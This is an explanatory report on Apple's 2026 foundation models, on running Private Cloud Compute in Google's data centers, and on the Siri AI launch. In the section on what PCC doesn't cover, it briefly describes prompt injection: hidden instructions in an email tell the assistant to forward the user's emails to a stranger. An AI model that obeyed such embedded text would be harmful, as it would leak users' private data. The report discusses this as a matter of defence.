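| Core, text | 45.6 | 23.3 | 31.1 | 66 |
| Cloud, text | 64.7 | 8.7 | 26.6 | 88 |
| Cloud, understanding images | 37.8 | 9.6 | 52.6 | 80 |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7 | 17.6 | 37.7 | 72 |

Core's win rate depends on whether it includes the cases in which graders had no preference. The new Core model won on 45.6% of all text prompts and on 66% of those where graders had a preference, so it won about twice as often as it lost. For images, Apple reports only that Core won more than 61% of the cases in which graders had a preference, which is a smaller advantage than on text. Apple doesn't explain whether "no preference" means that both answers were good or that both were bad.

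Cloud improved far more than Core. Graders preferred its predecessor's answer on fewer than one in eleven text prompts. In a separate test where graders scored each answer on its own, overall satisfaction was about 36% higher for Cloud than for the 2025 server model. Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than Cloud on text and 14% higher on images.

These are relative gains, and Apple doesn't give the scores behind them. Gains of 36% and 10% compound to about 50%, so if satisfaction is a percentage, the 2025 model can't have scored above roughly 67%, or Cloud Pro would exceed 100%. That fits the 2025 server model's poor showing against its rivals.

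Cloud Pro needs Nvidia chips in another company's data centers, and its average gain over Cloud on general prompts was only 10%. That average may understate Cloud Pro's advantage on the complex reasoning and multi-step tasks Apple built it for, because it probably includes many prompts that Cloud already handles well. On math, the gain was 14%. Apple published no results for tool use, which is Cloud Pro's main purpose and the ability that the personalized Siri most needs.

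Apple tested Core Advanced's speech and dictation but didn't publish a general text comparison for it, so Apple's figures don't show how much better it is than the much smaller Core. On a five-point scale, graders gave its voices 4.15 overall, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing speech system. For conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of even 0.1 points highly noticeable. A paper by Hwang and colleagues gives the same scores, but they work for Apple, so it isn't independent confirmation.

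The largest omission is any comparison with other companies' models. Apple published such comparisons in 2025, even though they were unflattering, but in June 2026 it compared its models only with each other and with its own earlier systems. A model can easily beat Apple's 2025 server model and still trail the best chatbots. The figures therefore show that Apple's models improved a lot, but not whether the agreement with Google closed the gap that led Apple to seek it.

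They also don't show how much of the improvement came from Google. Apple changed several things at once, including the amount of pre-training, the reinforcement learning and the use of Gemini's outputs. To isolate Gemini's effect, Apple would have to train a version without those outputs and compare the two. It hasn't released such a comparison.

### The missing technical report and the first outside test

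Apple promised more evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". In 2025 it released such a report on July 17, just over five weeks after announcing that year's models (Apple, 2025). The 2026 report doesn't seem to have come out by early December, six months after the announcement and well after the models reached the public. Apple also described the June results as a snapshot of models still in development, so the versions people use now may be better or worse than those the graders saw.

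Outsiders can test Apple's on-device and server models themselves, because developers can call them from their own apps. Simon's test of October 2026 is the most detailed so far. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced came last of four models but used about a third as much energy as the best open model. The sample is small, so each answer is worth five percentage points. Apple also advises developers not to use the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning, so Simon tested it on an acknowledged weakness. Apps can use one of Apple's server models for such tasks instead.

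## Running Siri requests in Google's data centers

AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centers, and the requests it handles can be very personal. To answer a question about a mother's flight, for example, Siri may have to send part of the user's email there. Until June 2026, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute (PCC) only on servers it designed. To get enough capacity for the new Siri that way, it would have had to commit to a huge data center buildout, which it has so far avoided, according to Ars Technica's *Apple says its AI is still private*.

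Apple says users give up no privacy when their Siri requests run in Google's data centers. Craig Federighi said of the requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026).

### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

When someone sends a text through iMessage, the phone encrypts it so that only the recipient's devices can decrypt it. Apple's servers only pass the message along, so they don't need to decrypt it. But a server running an AI model has to decrypt the request, because the model can't find a flight number in an email it can't read. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large language models. Whoever controls a server can normally read what's in its memory, including the decrypted request.

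Apple's June 2024 post introducing the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how data can leak from an ordinary cloud service. A software update might start logging more than the previous version. An administrator trying to rescue a failing server might copy users' data along with everything else, or a criminal might steal an administrator's password. Any of this can happen even if a company sincerely promises not to keep data, and outsiders have no way to check.

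### The 2024 design and its five requirements

The original PCC servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on iOS. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that protects the encryption keys. Apple designed the system around five requirements, which address different threats.

*Stateless computation* requires a PCC server to use a request only to answer it, and then delete it. The Secure Enclave also creates new encryption keys for the server's storage at every restart and doesn't save the old ones, so nobody can read anything left there by mistake.

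The second requirement, *enforceable guarantees*, is meant to make privacy depend on technology instead of good behavior. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, is one weak point in ordinary services. It often decrypts traffic, so an engineer who turns on extra logging could record thousands of requests. With PCC, the phone encrypts each request for the AI servers, and the load balancer never has the key. The servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance.

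*No privileged runtime access* limits what administrators can do. Apple left out the remote-control and debugging tools that staff normally use to fix servers. The system has no general-purpose logging either, so only specific, pre-approved measurements can leave a server.

*Non-targetability* protects against an attacker who breaks into one server and then steers a particular person's requests to it. PCC removes identifying details from the information used for routing. The phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. Suppose that group is 10 out of 1,000 (Apple doesn't give figures). An attacker who controlled one server could then decrypt at most about 1% of requests. For someone who sent 100 requests, the chance that at least one was encrypted for that server would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but the attacker couldn't choose whose requests to get. The text of a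 request can still identify its sender, for example if it includes an email with their name in it.

The last requirement, *verifiable transparency*, guards against Apple itself being mistaken or lying. Apple records a fingerprint of every software release in a public log that it can't alter without detection. It also committed to publishing the software within 90 days. An iPhone sends requests only to servers that prove they are running a release in the log.

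That proof is called *attestation*. As a server starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint, or measurement, of each piece of software. Changing one character of the code changes the fingerprint completely. A security chip signs the measurements with a key whose certificate traces back to a trusted manufacturer. The phone then compares the measurements with the log. If the log looks inconsistent, the phone does not send the request and alerts the user, according to Apple's support site.

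To guard against hardware tampering, Apple also took high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server. It then checked the servers again at the data center while an outside observer monitored the process.

### How Apple adapted the system to Google's servers

A cloud company usually rents out virtual machines, which are computers created in software that share a physical server. The company runs them on its own software, called the host, which can normally read all their memory. *Confidential computing* prevents this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the host can read only scrambled data.

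PCC on Google Cloud combines hardware from three companies. Intel processors protect the virtual machine with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The AI model runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. According to Nvidia, their confidential computing features isolate the work from the rest of the server and encrypt data as it moves between components. Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the server starts up with genuine firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, according to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

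In its June 8 post, Apple said it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. One reason is side-channel attacks. A malicious host that can't read a virtual machine's memory may still be able to work out secrets by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory they use. Ordinary confidential computing lets the cloud company run any host software and tries to keep that software out of the virtual machine. PCC also requires the host to prove what software it is running, so Google couldn't secretly install a version that spies on the virtual machines. Apple and Google built an open-source host for this purpose.

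Apple added several other protections:

- For any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, attestation depends on at least two "roots of trust" from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware that all the other checks rely on.
- Apple keeps a record of all the Google hardware in the system. It can add entries to this record but can't secretly remove or change them, so a swapped machine should be easier to detect.
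- The keys for decrypting requests stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.
- A dedicated process does the first reading of each incoming request, and the system frequently restarts the software that handles many users' requests.

The second root of trust matters because Google makes Titan, so if the phone relied on Titan alone, Google would be vouching for its own servers. With two vendors, an attacker who stole Intel's signing keys, for example, would still have to defeat another company's check. But Apple hasn't said which roots protect which components, so it's hard to judge how independent the checks are.

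Separating the keys limits the damage from a break-in. An attacker who took over the machine that reads requests could see those passing through it, but couldn't steal the keys and decrypt other requests later.

Google also can't change the PCC software by itself. "Apple devices are only allowed to talk to software that's been signed by Apple," executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes said, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). This protects users from Google, but not from Apple, which could sign bad software. The main protection against that is the public log, where Apple would have to list the bad release and researchers could find it.

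Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave more detail at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco that month. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), he ranked cloud AI systems on four levels:

| Level | What protects the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly the company's policies |
| 1 | Sealed-off AI servers with checked startup software and tamper-resistant logs |
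| 2 | Also public verification, anonymous requests and no way to target a user |
| 3 | Also defenses against advanced side-channel attacks and tampered hardware |

Apple wrote this scale and designed PCC to reach the top of it, so the ranking isn't independent. It does show that Apple considers confidential computing inadequate on its own.

### One request, from the phone to the reply

Apple hasn't published the full route a request takes to Google's servers, so the steps below combine the 2024 design with what Apple said in June 2026. As an example, suppose a user asks Siri when her mother's flight lands and whether they can still make their lunch reservation.

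1. The phone decides which model to use. There are three places a request can run, as 9to5Mac explains: the device, Apple's servers and Google's. Apple tries to use the most private one that can do the job. If this request needs Cloud Pro, the phone gathers the relevant data, such as the airline's email.
2. The phone gets a single-use credential showing that it's allowed to use the service. Apple signs this credential without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature.
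3. The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. A load balancer offers a small group of servers.
4. The phone checks the servers' attestations against the public log. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, then sends it.
5. Inside the confidential virtual machine, the software decrypts the request and passes it to the model on the GPUs.
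6. The server encrypts the reply, returns it and deletes the data. If the reply is a command, such as one to search Messages for the lunch plan, the phone may run it and send the results back for another round.

The blind signature in step 2 relies on some neat arithmetic. In the textbook version, Apple has a public key, made up of the numbers N and e, and a secret number d. The phone picks a random token m and a second random number r. It then sends Apple

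m · rᵉ (mod N)

Apple signs this by raising it to the power d. Since e and d cancel each other out, the result is

mᵈ · r (mod N)

The phone divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the token arrives with a request, Apple can confirm that the signature is valid but can't tell which phone requested it.

If everything works as Apple describes, this is what each party could see:

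| Stage | Apple | Google | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Getting the credential | That an eligible device asked for one | Nothing | That the phone contacted Apple |
| Passing through the relay | Which model the request needs, but not the phone's address | Possibly the same routing details | The relay company sees the phone's address, but not the request |
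| Arriving at the server | Routing details | Encrypted data, its size and the time | Encrypted data |
| Running the model | Pre-approved measurements | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Nothing |
| Returning the reply | Pre-approved measurements | Encrypted data, its size and the time | Encrypted data |

Google can tell roughly how busy its servers are with Apple's requests, but it shouldn't be able to read the requests or connect them to people. To do either, it would have to defeat the hardware protections or get help from someone who could sign PCC software.

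Google has also agreed in its contract with Apple not to train on Apple customers' queries, 9to5Mac reports. This restriction would matter mainly if the technical protections failed and Google could read the queries.

### The Google Cloud permission prompt

In July 2026, iPhone users began seeing a message asking for permission to send data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* reports that the message appeared with shape-generation features in Apple's iWork apps on iOS 26 and similar features in the Freeform app in the iOS 27 beta. Users could allow the transfer once or always. Google is not allowed to train on the data or keep it long-term, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

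Both sites connected the prompt to PCC, but it may concern a different service. PCC is supposed to make it impossible for Google to keep any data, so a rule against keeping it "long-term" would be an odd way to describe PCC. Apple had also said that its image model runs on Apple's own chips and that only Cloud Pro runs at Google. But the wording about retention is MacDailyNews' summary, and Apple may have used loose language in a short message. If these features do bypass PCC, users depend on Google to keep its word about that data.

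### What the system doesn't cover

PCC protects a request from people who shouldn't read it, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Cloud Pro could still pick the wrong email, for example. Apple hires an independent auditor to examine how it prepares PCC servers, but it states on its page about these audits that they offer no assurance about its AI services.

Attestation also doesn't stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in an email or web page. A message about the mother's flight might contain text telling the assistant to forward the user's other emails to a stranger. Attestation shows that the server is running the right software, but the model on that server can still follow the hidden instructions. Preventing this requires other protections, such as training the model to ignore such text or having the phone ask the user before it sends anything.

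A more capable assistant makes this worse because it can reach more data. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that Siri AI needs deep access to personal data that Apple has walled off for years to run errands across apps. When iOS 27 came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026). Restricting access reduces what an attacker could get through the assistant, wherever the model runs.

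Starting with iOS 27, Apple also asks users to opt in to sharing their data with Apple for AI training, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). This doesn't break Apple's promises about PCC if users really have a choice, but it makes Federighi's "never accessible to anyone" a less complete description of Siri as a whole.

### Trust in the chip makers

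Confidential computing depends on complicated chips working as designed. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that the technology only shifts trust from the cloud company to manufacturers such as Intel, Nvidia and Apple. It points out that researchers are still finding new flaws related to Spectre and Meltdown eight years after those processor vulnerabilities became public. It also says users can't fully verify any private AI cloud today.

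The shift is useful, so the essay's phrase "only shifts" may be a little harsh. A cloud company's staff have many ordinary reasons to access its servers, while a processor's designer in another country would need a secret flaw and a way to exploit it. But the essay is right that the result is weaker than the encryption in iMessage, where the server never has a readable copy of the message.

Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, is more pessimistic about the hardware. It said in April that more vulnerabilities in confidential computing become known every year and that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. It still expresses confidence in the technology and credits PCC with taking it further, because Apple logs every release publicly and Apple devices check that log.

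Apple's design addresses part of this criticism. The second root of trust is meant to keep one vendor's failure from exposing users, and checking the host makes it harder to exploit a flaw from inside the server. Neither would necessarily stop someone with physical access to the machine. On its own servers, Apple dealt with that risk with imaging, sealed cases and tamper switches. Its June post describes a record of Google's hardware but doesn't mention equivalent inspections.

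Nvidia went further than Apple's engineers in its announcement, telling users that "not even the system's builders" can look at their data. That is true only if the protections work, and the builders are the people best placed to know of any weaknesses.

### Whether outsiders can check

Early reactions to PCC were mostly favorable. The developer Willison (2024) called the details "pretty extraordinary" and was most impressed by the technical guarantees and public verification. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) described it as a bold step forward but warned that some of the risks were in the details. Both were judging Apple's description of servers built on Apple's chips, so neither is an endorsement of the version at Google.

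flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* is the harshest review of the new version. The security blog notes that Apple's Secure Enclave is absent from Google's servers, and it objects that Apple offers no reproducible build. A reproducible build lets anyone turn a program's source code into exactly the same finished software that the company distributes. Without one, the blog argues, outsiders can't confirm that the source code Apple publishes is what the servers run.

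This is a real weakness, but it doesn't make the system unverifiable. The phone checks the finished software, or binary, and Apple has promised to publish all the binaries. Researchers can study a binary directly, though this is slower and more likely to miss something. flyingpenguin also cites a Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which found eight serious ways to pass attestation while the measurements were incomplete. Those flaws were in Meta's system and aren't evidence that Apple made the same mistakes, but they show that attestation can guarantee less than it seems to if the measurements leave something out.

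Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the version of PCC that runs on Apple's chips. The bug is in the software that sets up a server when it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's setup instructions could write files with full administrative rights and redirect data about the server's operation to an outside machine. Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000.

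The researcher found the bug with Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software on a Mac. This is good evidence that Apple's openness works, since someone outside the company found a flaw that its own reviewers had missed. The bug also shows the limits of attestation, because a phone would have accepted the flawed software as a genuine Apple release.

Google and Apple both say the new version meets the same standard. In Google's June 11 post, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla wrote that the platform meets Apple's "rigorous security, confidentiality, and transparency goals". MacRumors reported that Apple says outside researchers can verify the capacity in Google's cloud too. But Apple had acknowledged on June 8 that the protections there weren't complete.

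### Government demands and the location of servers

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. Sandhu also thought the expansion had more to do with Apple's dependence on Google's models than with privacy.

If PCC works, Google would have little to give a government that demanded records, because it doesn't store the requests, have the keys or know who sent what. To get more, the government would have to force a change to the system. It could order Apple to sign altered software, which would appear in the public log, or order Google to tamper with the machines, which the hardware checks are meant to reveal. A government finding a way around these checks is therefore a greater danger than Google answering an ordinary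 demand for records.

A server's location affects which government can try to obtain the data on it, but Apple and Google haven't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use, InfoQ noted. This is also a problem for businesses with strict rules about where their data may go. In a June post on Apple's forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how an app could find out where PCC had processed a request and whether it could keep requests within one region. The phone can use attestation to check what software a server runs, but not what country it's in.

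### What Apple has delivered since June

Apple said on June 8 that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. It didn't say which protections were still missing. Adding them gradually was a reasonable way to test a new system, but Federighi's unqualified assurance that day described a system that Apple hadn't finished.

Apple also promised to publish the software, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers, and update its PCC Security Guide. Researchers need the live servers because the existing research environment runs on a Mac, which can't reproduce Intel's TDX or Nvidia's GPUs.

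| Promise | What is known |
|---|---|
| Technical talk at the Confidential Computing Summit | Krstić gave it in June 2026 |
| Complete protections by the end of the summer preview | No announcement on Apple's security research blog by October 9 |
| Published software for the Google servers | Unconfirmed |
| Research tools and access to live servers | Not announced on the blog by October 9 |
| Updated Security Guide | Not announced on the blog by October 9 |

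On October 9, several weeks after Siri AI became available to the public, the latest PCC post listed on that blog was the one from June 8. Apple could have completed the protections without announcing it, and it may have released the guide or tools elsewhere or since then. It promised the guide and the details of the research program "later this year", so it has until the end of December.

The published software is harder to assess because Apple lists releases in the log and may not write a blog post about them. If Apple applied its 2024 rule to the preview, any software it logged on June 8 was due for publication by September 6. It is also unclear whether the open-source host is fully available for inspection.

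Apple was quicker to let outside researchers check the original system. It announced PCC in June 2024 and released the guide, the research environment and part of the source code on October 24, the same month it released the first Apple Intelligence features. It also offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple released the Google version to the public while outside researchers were still waiting for at least some of the promised means of checking it.

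The independent audits don't fill the gap yet. As of July 2026, the latest audit Apple listed covered the year that ended on April 30, more than five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google's servers.

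## Siri AI in use since September 2026

Apple released Siri AI on September 14, 2026, as part of iOS 27. It called the assistant a beta, meaning unfinished software that people can already use. Siri AI is the personalized Siri of 2024 under a new name, with a general chatbot added.

### What Apple released

Apple showed Siri AI on June 8 (Apple, 2026). It can use personal data and act inside apps, as Apple promised in 2024, and it can also hold a conversation and answer general questions. For example, a user can ask when a musician is coming to town, get an answer from the web, and ask a follow-up without repeating the musician's name.

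A new Siri app saves these conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Users can still open Siri by saying "Hey Siri" or holding the side button, and on an iPhone they can also swipe down from the top of the screen. The swipe opens a search box that Siri now shares with Spotlight, Apple's tool for finding apps and files. According to MacStories, the box detects whether the user wants to open an app or ask a question.

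The camera has a Siri mode that can estimate the nutrition in a plate of food or split a restaurant bill (payment works only in the US). Siri can also draft text almost anywhere the user types. In Mail and Messages, it imitates how the user normally writes to each person, so someone who always sends their manager short bullet points will get a draft in that format.

### The three promises of 2024

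In 2024 Apple promised personal context, onscreen awareness and in-app actions. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, by the technology journalist David Pogue (2026), is one of the most detailed public records of how these features work in daily life. It includes requests from a busy 24 hours in September, with Siri's answers. The table compares Apple's original examples with some of Pogue's.

| Promise | Apple's example in 2024 | Pogue's example in 2026 |
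|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Find out when the user's mother's flight lands | Asked what time his flight was, Siri gave the airline, flight number and departure time |
| Onscreen awareness | Add an address in a text to the sender's contact card | Told to "send this to Nicki" after someone took a photo with his phone, Siri sent her the photo |
| In-app actions | Find a photo, brighten it and put it in a note | Told to change "except" to "accept" in some dictated text, Siri made the correction |

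Apple has clearly delivered personal context. Siri also found Pogue's hotel membership number while he was at a check-in desk, and an email in which his upcoming festival interviewer mentioned a job at CNN. Pogue's flight question was easier than the one in Apple's airport demonstration, though. He wanted the scheduled departure time of his own flight, while the demonstration involved the live arrival time of someone else's.

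Onscreen awareness also works, at least for simple requests. In Apple's June example, a user who receives a text about a potluck can ask Siri what to bring, then have it add a recipe to Notes.

In-app actions are the least complete of the three. In 2024 Apple promised hundreds of them, and in June 2026 it promised "even more systemwide app actions" without giving a number. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell reviewed an earlier, larger test by Pogue. He thought Siri's failures in that test showed that Apple needs to connect it to more apps, including Health. Health is Apple's own app, so outside developers aren't responsible for that gap.

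Siri can search the content of another company's app only if the developer has connected the app to Spotlight, and it can act in the app only through actions the developer has declared. A user might therefore find that Siri can search one messaging app but not another, with no obvious reason why.

The iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 16 models covered by the false-advertising settlement can all run Siri AI. Their owners eventually got the features shown in Apple's commercials, in some cases two years after buying the phone.

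### How Siri AI handles a request

Suppose a user asks, "Is the exhibition Priya texted me about open late enough for me to go after lunch tomorrow? If it is, put it in my calendar." To answer, Siri needs to get the museum's name from a message, the time lunch ends from the calendar and the museum's closing time from the web.

Apple says Siri AI relies on its foundation models and on a "system orchestrator", software that coordinates the other parts. The orchestrator can use the App Toolbox, which is presumably the catalog of actions that apps offer, and the Spotlight index, a catalog that the phone prepares in advance so that it doesn't have to read every message each time someone asks a question. Apple rebuilt this index for Siri AI and made it more comprehensive, according to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026).

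Apple hasn't laid out the full sequence of steps, but the request would probably go like this:

1. A model interprets the request and works out which facts are missing.
2. The orchestrator searches the index and finds Priya's text, which names the city museum. It also finds the calendar entry for lunch, from 1:00 to 2:30.
3. Siri looks up the museum's Saturday hours on the web and finds that it closes at 5:00.
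4. A model compares the times and decides that the user can go.
5. The model writes a command to create a calendar event, with a title, a date and a start time.
6. The orchestrator passes the command to the Calendar app, which creates the event and reports that it worked. Siri then tells the user.

The next table separates what Apple has stated about these steps from what is inferred.

| Part of the task | What Apple has stated | What is inferred |
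|---|---|---|
| Finding the text and the lunch | The Spotlight index works entirely on the device | The phone selects a few relevant items and ignores the rest |
| Choosing a model | Models run on the device and on Private Cloud Compute | A request with this many steps probably goes to a server |
| Checking the museum's hours | Siri gets current information from the web, without relying on Google Search | Apple uses a search system of its own |
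| Creating the event | The App Toolbox works entirely on the device | A model fills in the details and the Calendar app does the rest |

The phone has to select which data to send to the model because people have so much of it. For example, 50,000 messages averaging 20 tokens each come to a million tokens. Sending them all with every question would be slow and expensive, and would expose far more private information than necessary. If the index narrows the search to ten messages, the model has to process only about 200 tokens of messages.

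The index stays on the phone, but if a server model works out the answer, the phone has to send it at least the relevant part of Priya's text. Private Cloud Compute is supposed to keep Apple and Google from reading that text on the server.

Siri can also miss things that the index doesn't describe well. Pogue asked for the photo of himself with Tim Cook, and Siri couldn't find it. He thought this was because he had never labeled Cook as a person in his photo library. Siri easily found photos of him at Apple Park, Apple's headquarters. A better language model might not have found the Cook photo either, because it can work only with what the search returns.

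Apple didn't say in its June announcement which model answers which kind of request. Given what it has published about the models, a small on-device model could handle a simple command, AFM 3 Cloud an everyday question, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro a task with many steps, such as the museum request. In Siri, the software chooses the model. Users can apparently choose Cloud Pro themselves in Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, where it is a new option in the "Use Model" action (Viticci, 2026, *iOS and iPadOS 27*).

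The source of Siri's web answers is also partly unknown. Craig Federighi said in June 2026 that Siri doesn't rely on Google Search for its knowledge. The most likely source is the search feature that Apple was reportedly building in 2025.

Creating the event is the riskiest step, since a wrong command can change the user's data. Siri sometimes asks before creating one. When Pogue asked for the dates of his son's family weekend at college, Siri gave them and offered to add them to his calendar.

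### Languages, devices and usage limits

Siri AI worked only in English at first, according to Gizmodo. On October 26, Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish with the release of iOS 27.2 and matching updates for its other devices. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple promising Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

That will bring the total to ten, compared with the 16 languages Apple Intelligence as a whole supported in June, counting the two forms of written Chinese separately. The six missing from Siri AI are Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and Simplified Chinese. People speak the first five mainly in the European Union, where Siri AI isn't available on phones. Simplified Chinese is the standard script in mainland China, where Siri AI isn't available on any device. Apple may have prioritized the languages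 that would reach the most users, though it hasn't said so.

Siri AI runs on these devices:

- iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and every iPhone 16 or later model
- iPads with an M1 or later chip, and the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip
- Macs with an M1 or later chip
- Apple Vision Pro
- Apple Watch Series 10 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby

Christoffel (2026), in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*, gives the full list of supported devices. Not all of them get every feature. The expressive voices and more accurate dictation need the larger on-device model, so an iPhone 16 can run Siri AI but gets neither.

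Some features also have usage limits because they rely on powerful server models. 9to5Mac reported from Apple's September event that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, include a higher limit. It's unclear how many requests a user without a subscription can make.

### How well it works

In most published tests of Siri AI, one person tries it on their own data. This is hard to avoid, since only the owner of an inbox can easily tell whether Siri picked the right email, so few tests produce scores that readers can compare.

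In the most extensive test, Pogue gave the released version of the new Siri 125 requests after using the beta all summer. They included "What's my driver's license number?" and "What are people waiting on me for?" He called the new Siri "a life changer". Snell agreed that it "really works", and said the results included some surprising successes and a few failures.

Pogue chose the requests himself, and he had probably learned what Siri was good at from using the beta over the summer. His test is therefore good evidence of how much Siri can do, but weaker evidence of how often it would fail for a new user.

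In one of the failures in Pogue's 24-hour log, Siri gave an accurate but useless answer. He was hungry between two conference sessions and asked for "the closest food of any kind". Siri sent him to a Farmer's Fridge vending machine about 450 feet away, but it was inside a locked federal building.

Other users have reported similar successes with personal data. The podcaster podfeet (2026) describes one in *Siri Successes and Failures*. While recording a video about an app called Blip, they couldn't remember whether they had ever donated to it. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation.

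#### Compared with the old Siri

The old Siri set a low standard. In January 2025 the blogger Paul Kafasis asked it who had won each Super Bowl, which is easy to look up. Even with generous marking, it got 20 of the 58 games right, or 34%, according to Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025).

The new Siri is much better at interpreting what people say. In Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), Nick Heer tried requests from an early Siri demonstration, as he had in 2018. When asked for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, the old Siri always had trouble with "near my office", but the June beta of Siri AI handled it flawlessly.

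Siri also keeps track of a conversation. A Techlicious reviewer compared the old and new versions for about two weeks in July. The reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri listed two, at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when told to turn on "those" as well. The reviewer called the new version a clear improvement but found a couple of the most heavily promoted features still disappointing.

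Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's June keynote on the first developer beta, using the tester's own data. Siri did as well as it had in Apple's examples in nearly all the tests. In June 2024, by contrast, Apple didn't let any outsider try the features it had shown.

Siri has apparently become worse at some things it used to do well. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the released version "really capable" but complained that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. Podfeet relies on Siri during long walks and found it "very hit or miss" after the update.

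The new architecture may explain the delay, since Apple meant the rebuilt Siri to use one system for everything, including familiar commands. If a language model now interprets every request, "pause" goes through much of the same process as a question about a museum. This explanation is only a guess. Apple could probably fix the delay by adding shortcuts for the most common commands.

#### Compared with ChatGPT and Gemini

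Direct comparisons of Siri AI with other chatbots are small and informal. Grabham (2026) put the same ten questions to Siri AI and Gemini in June (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*), and did the same with Siri AI and ChatGPT in July (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*). Ten questions can reveal differences in style but are too few to show which assistant is more accurate. If two assistants each get 80% of such questions right on average, one will still beat the other by two or more in about 39% of ten-question tests. Both comparisons also used a beta version of Siri AI.

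Experienced reviewers disagree about whether Siri AI can replace a chatbot. Mayo (2026), in *The New Siri AI*, found the summer beta good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use. It could answer trivia questions, and calling up Siri was easier than opening the ChatGPT app. Viticci, the editor of MacStories, considers Siri's models "subpar" and wouldn't use them instead of ChatGPT for anything harder than a simple factual question. He adds that Apple's models score far below the best models on benchmarks.

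These opinions are compatible because Mayo was describing quick questions, while Viticci's work depends on AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which Siri AI wasn't designed to do. A user with simple needs may care more about convenience than about the quality of the model. In *iOS 27 preview*, Smith (2026) reached a verdict between the two, calling Siri AI "practical but plain".

Viticci still called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air". He pointed out that it is built into the device, can access the user's personal information, and can act inside the apps people already use. ChatGPT may be better at reasoning, but it can't answer a question about a hotel membership number saved in Apple's Notes app unless the user gives it the information. Apple has this advantage partly because it decides what other assistants can do on an iPhone. Viticci asked whether Siri AI is "only passable"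 because of this.

Habit may be the main obstacle for many people. Snell struggled to remember to use Siri because he had trained himself not to. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reports using the old Siri for little more than reminders, timers, music and messages sent while driving.

It's unclear how many people use Siri AI. Apple's total of 2.5 billion active devices doesn't help much, because it includes older devices, devices set to unsupported languages, and iPhones in the EU and China.

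### The dispute in the European Union

Siri AI isn't available on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the EU. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open some of their features to competitors.

Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. A rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files. Apple warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

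As an alternative, Apple designed a "Trusted System Agent", a software intermediary between other companies' assistants and the user's data. A rival assistant would presumably have to request what it needed from this software instead of reading the user's messages directly. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU right away and phase in the agent over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, rejected this and all of Apple's other proposals.

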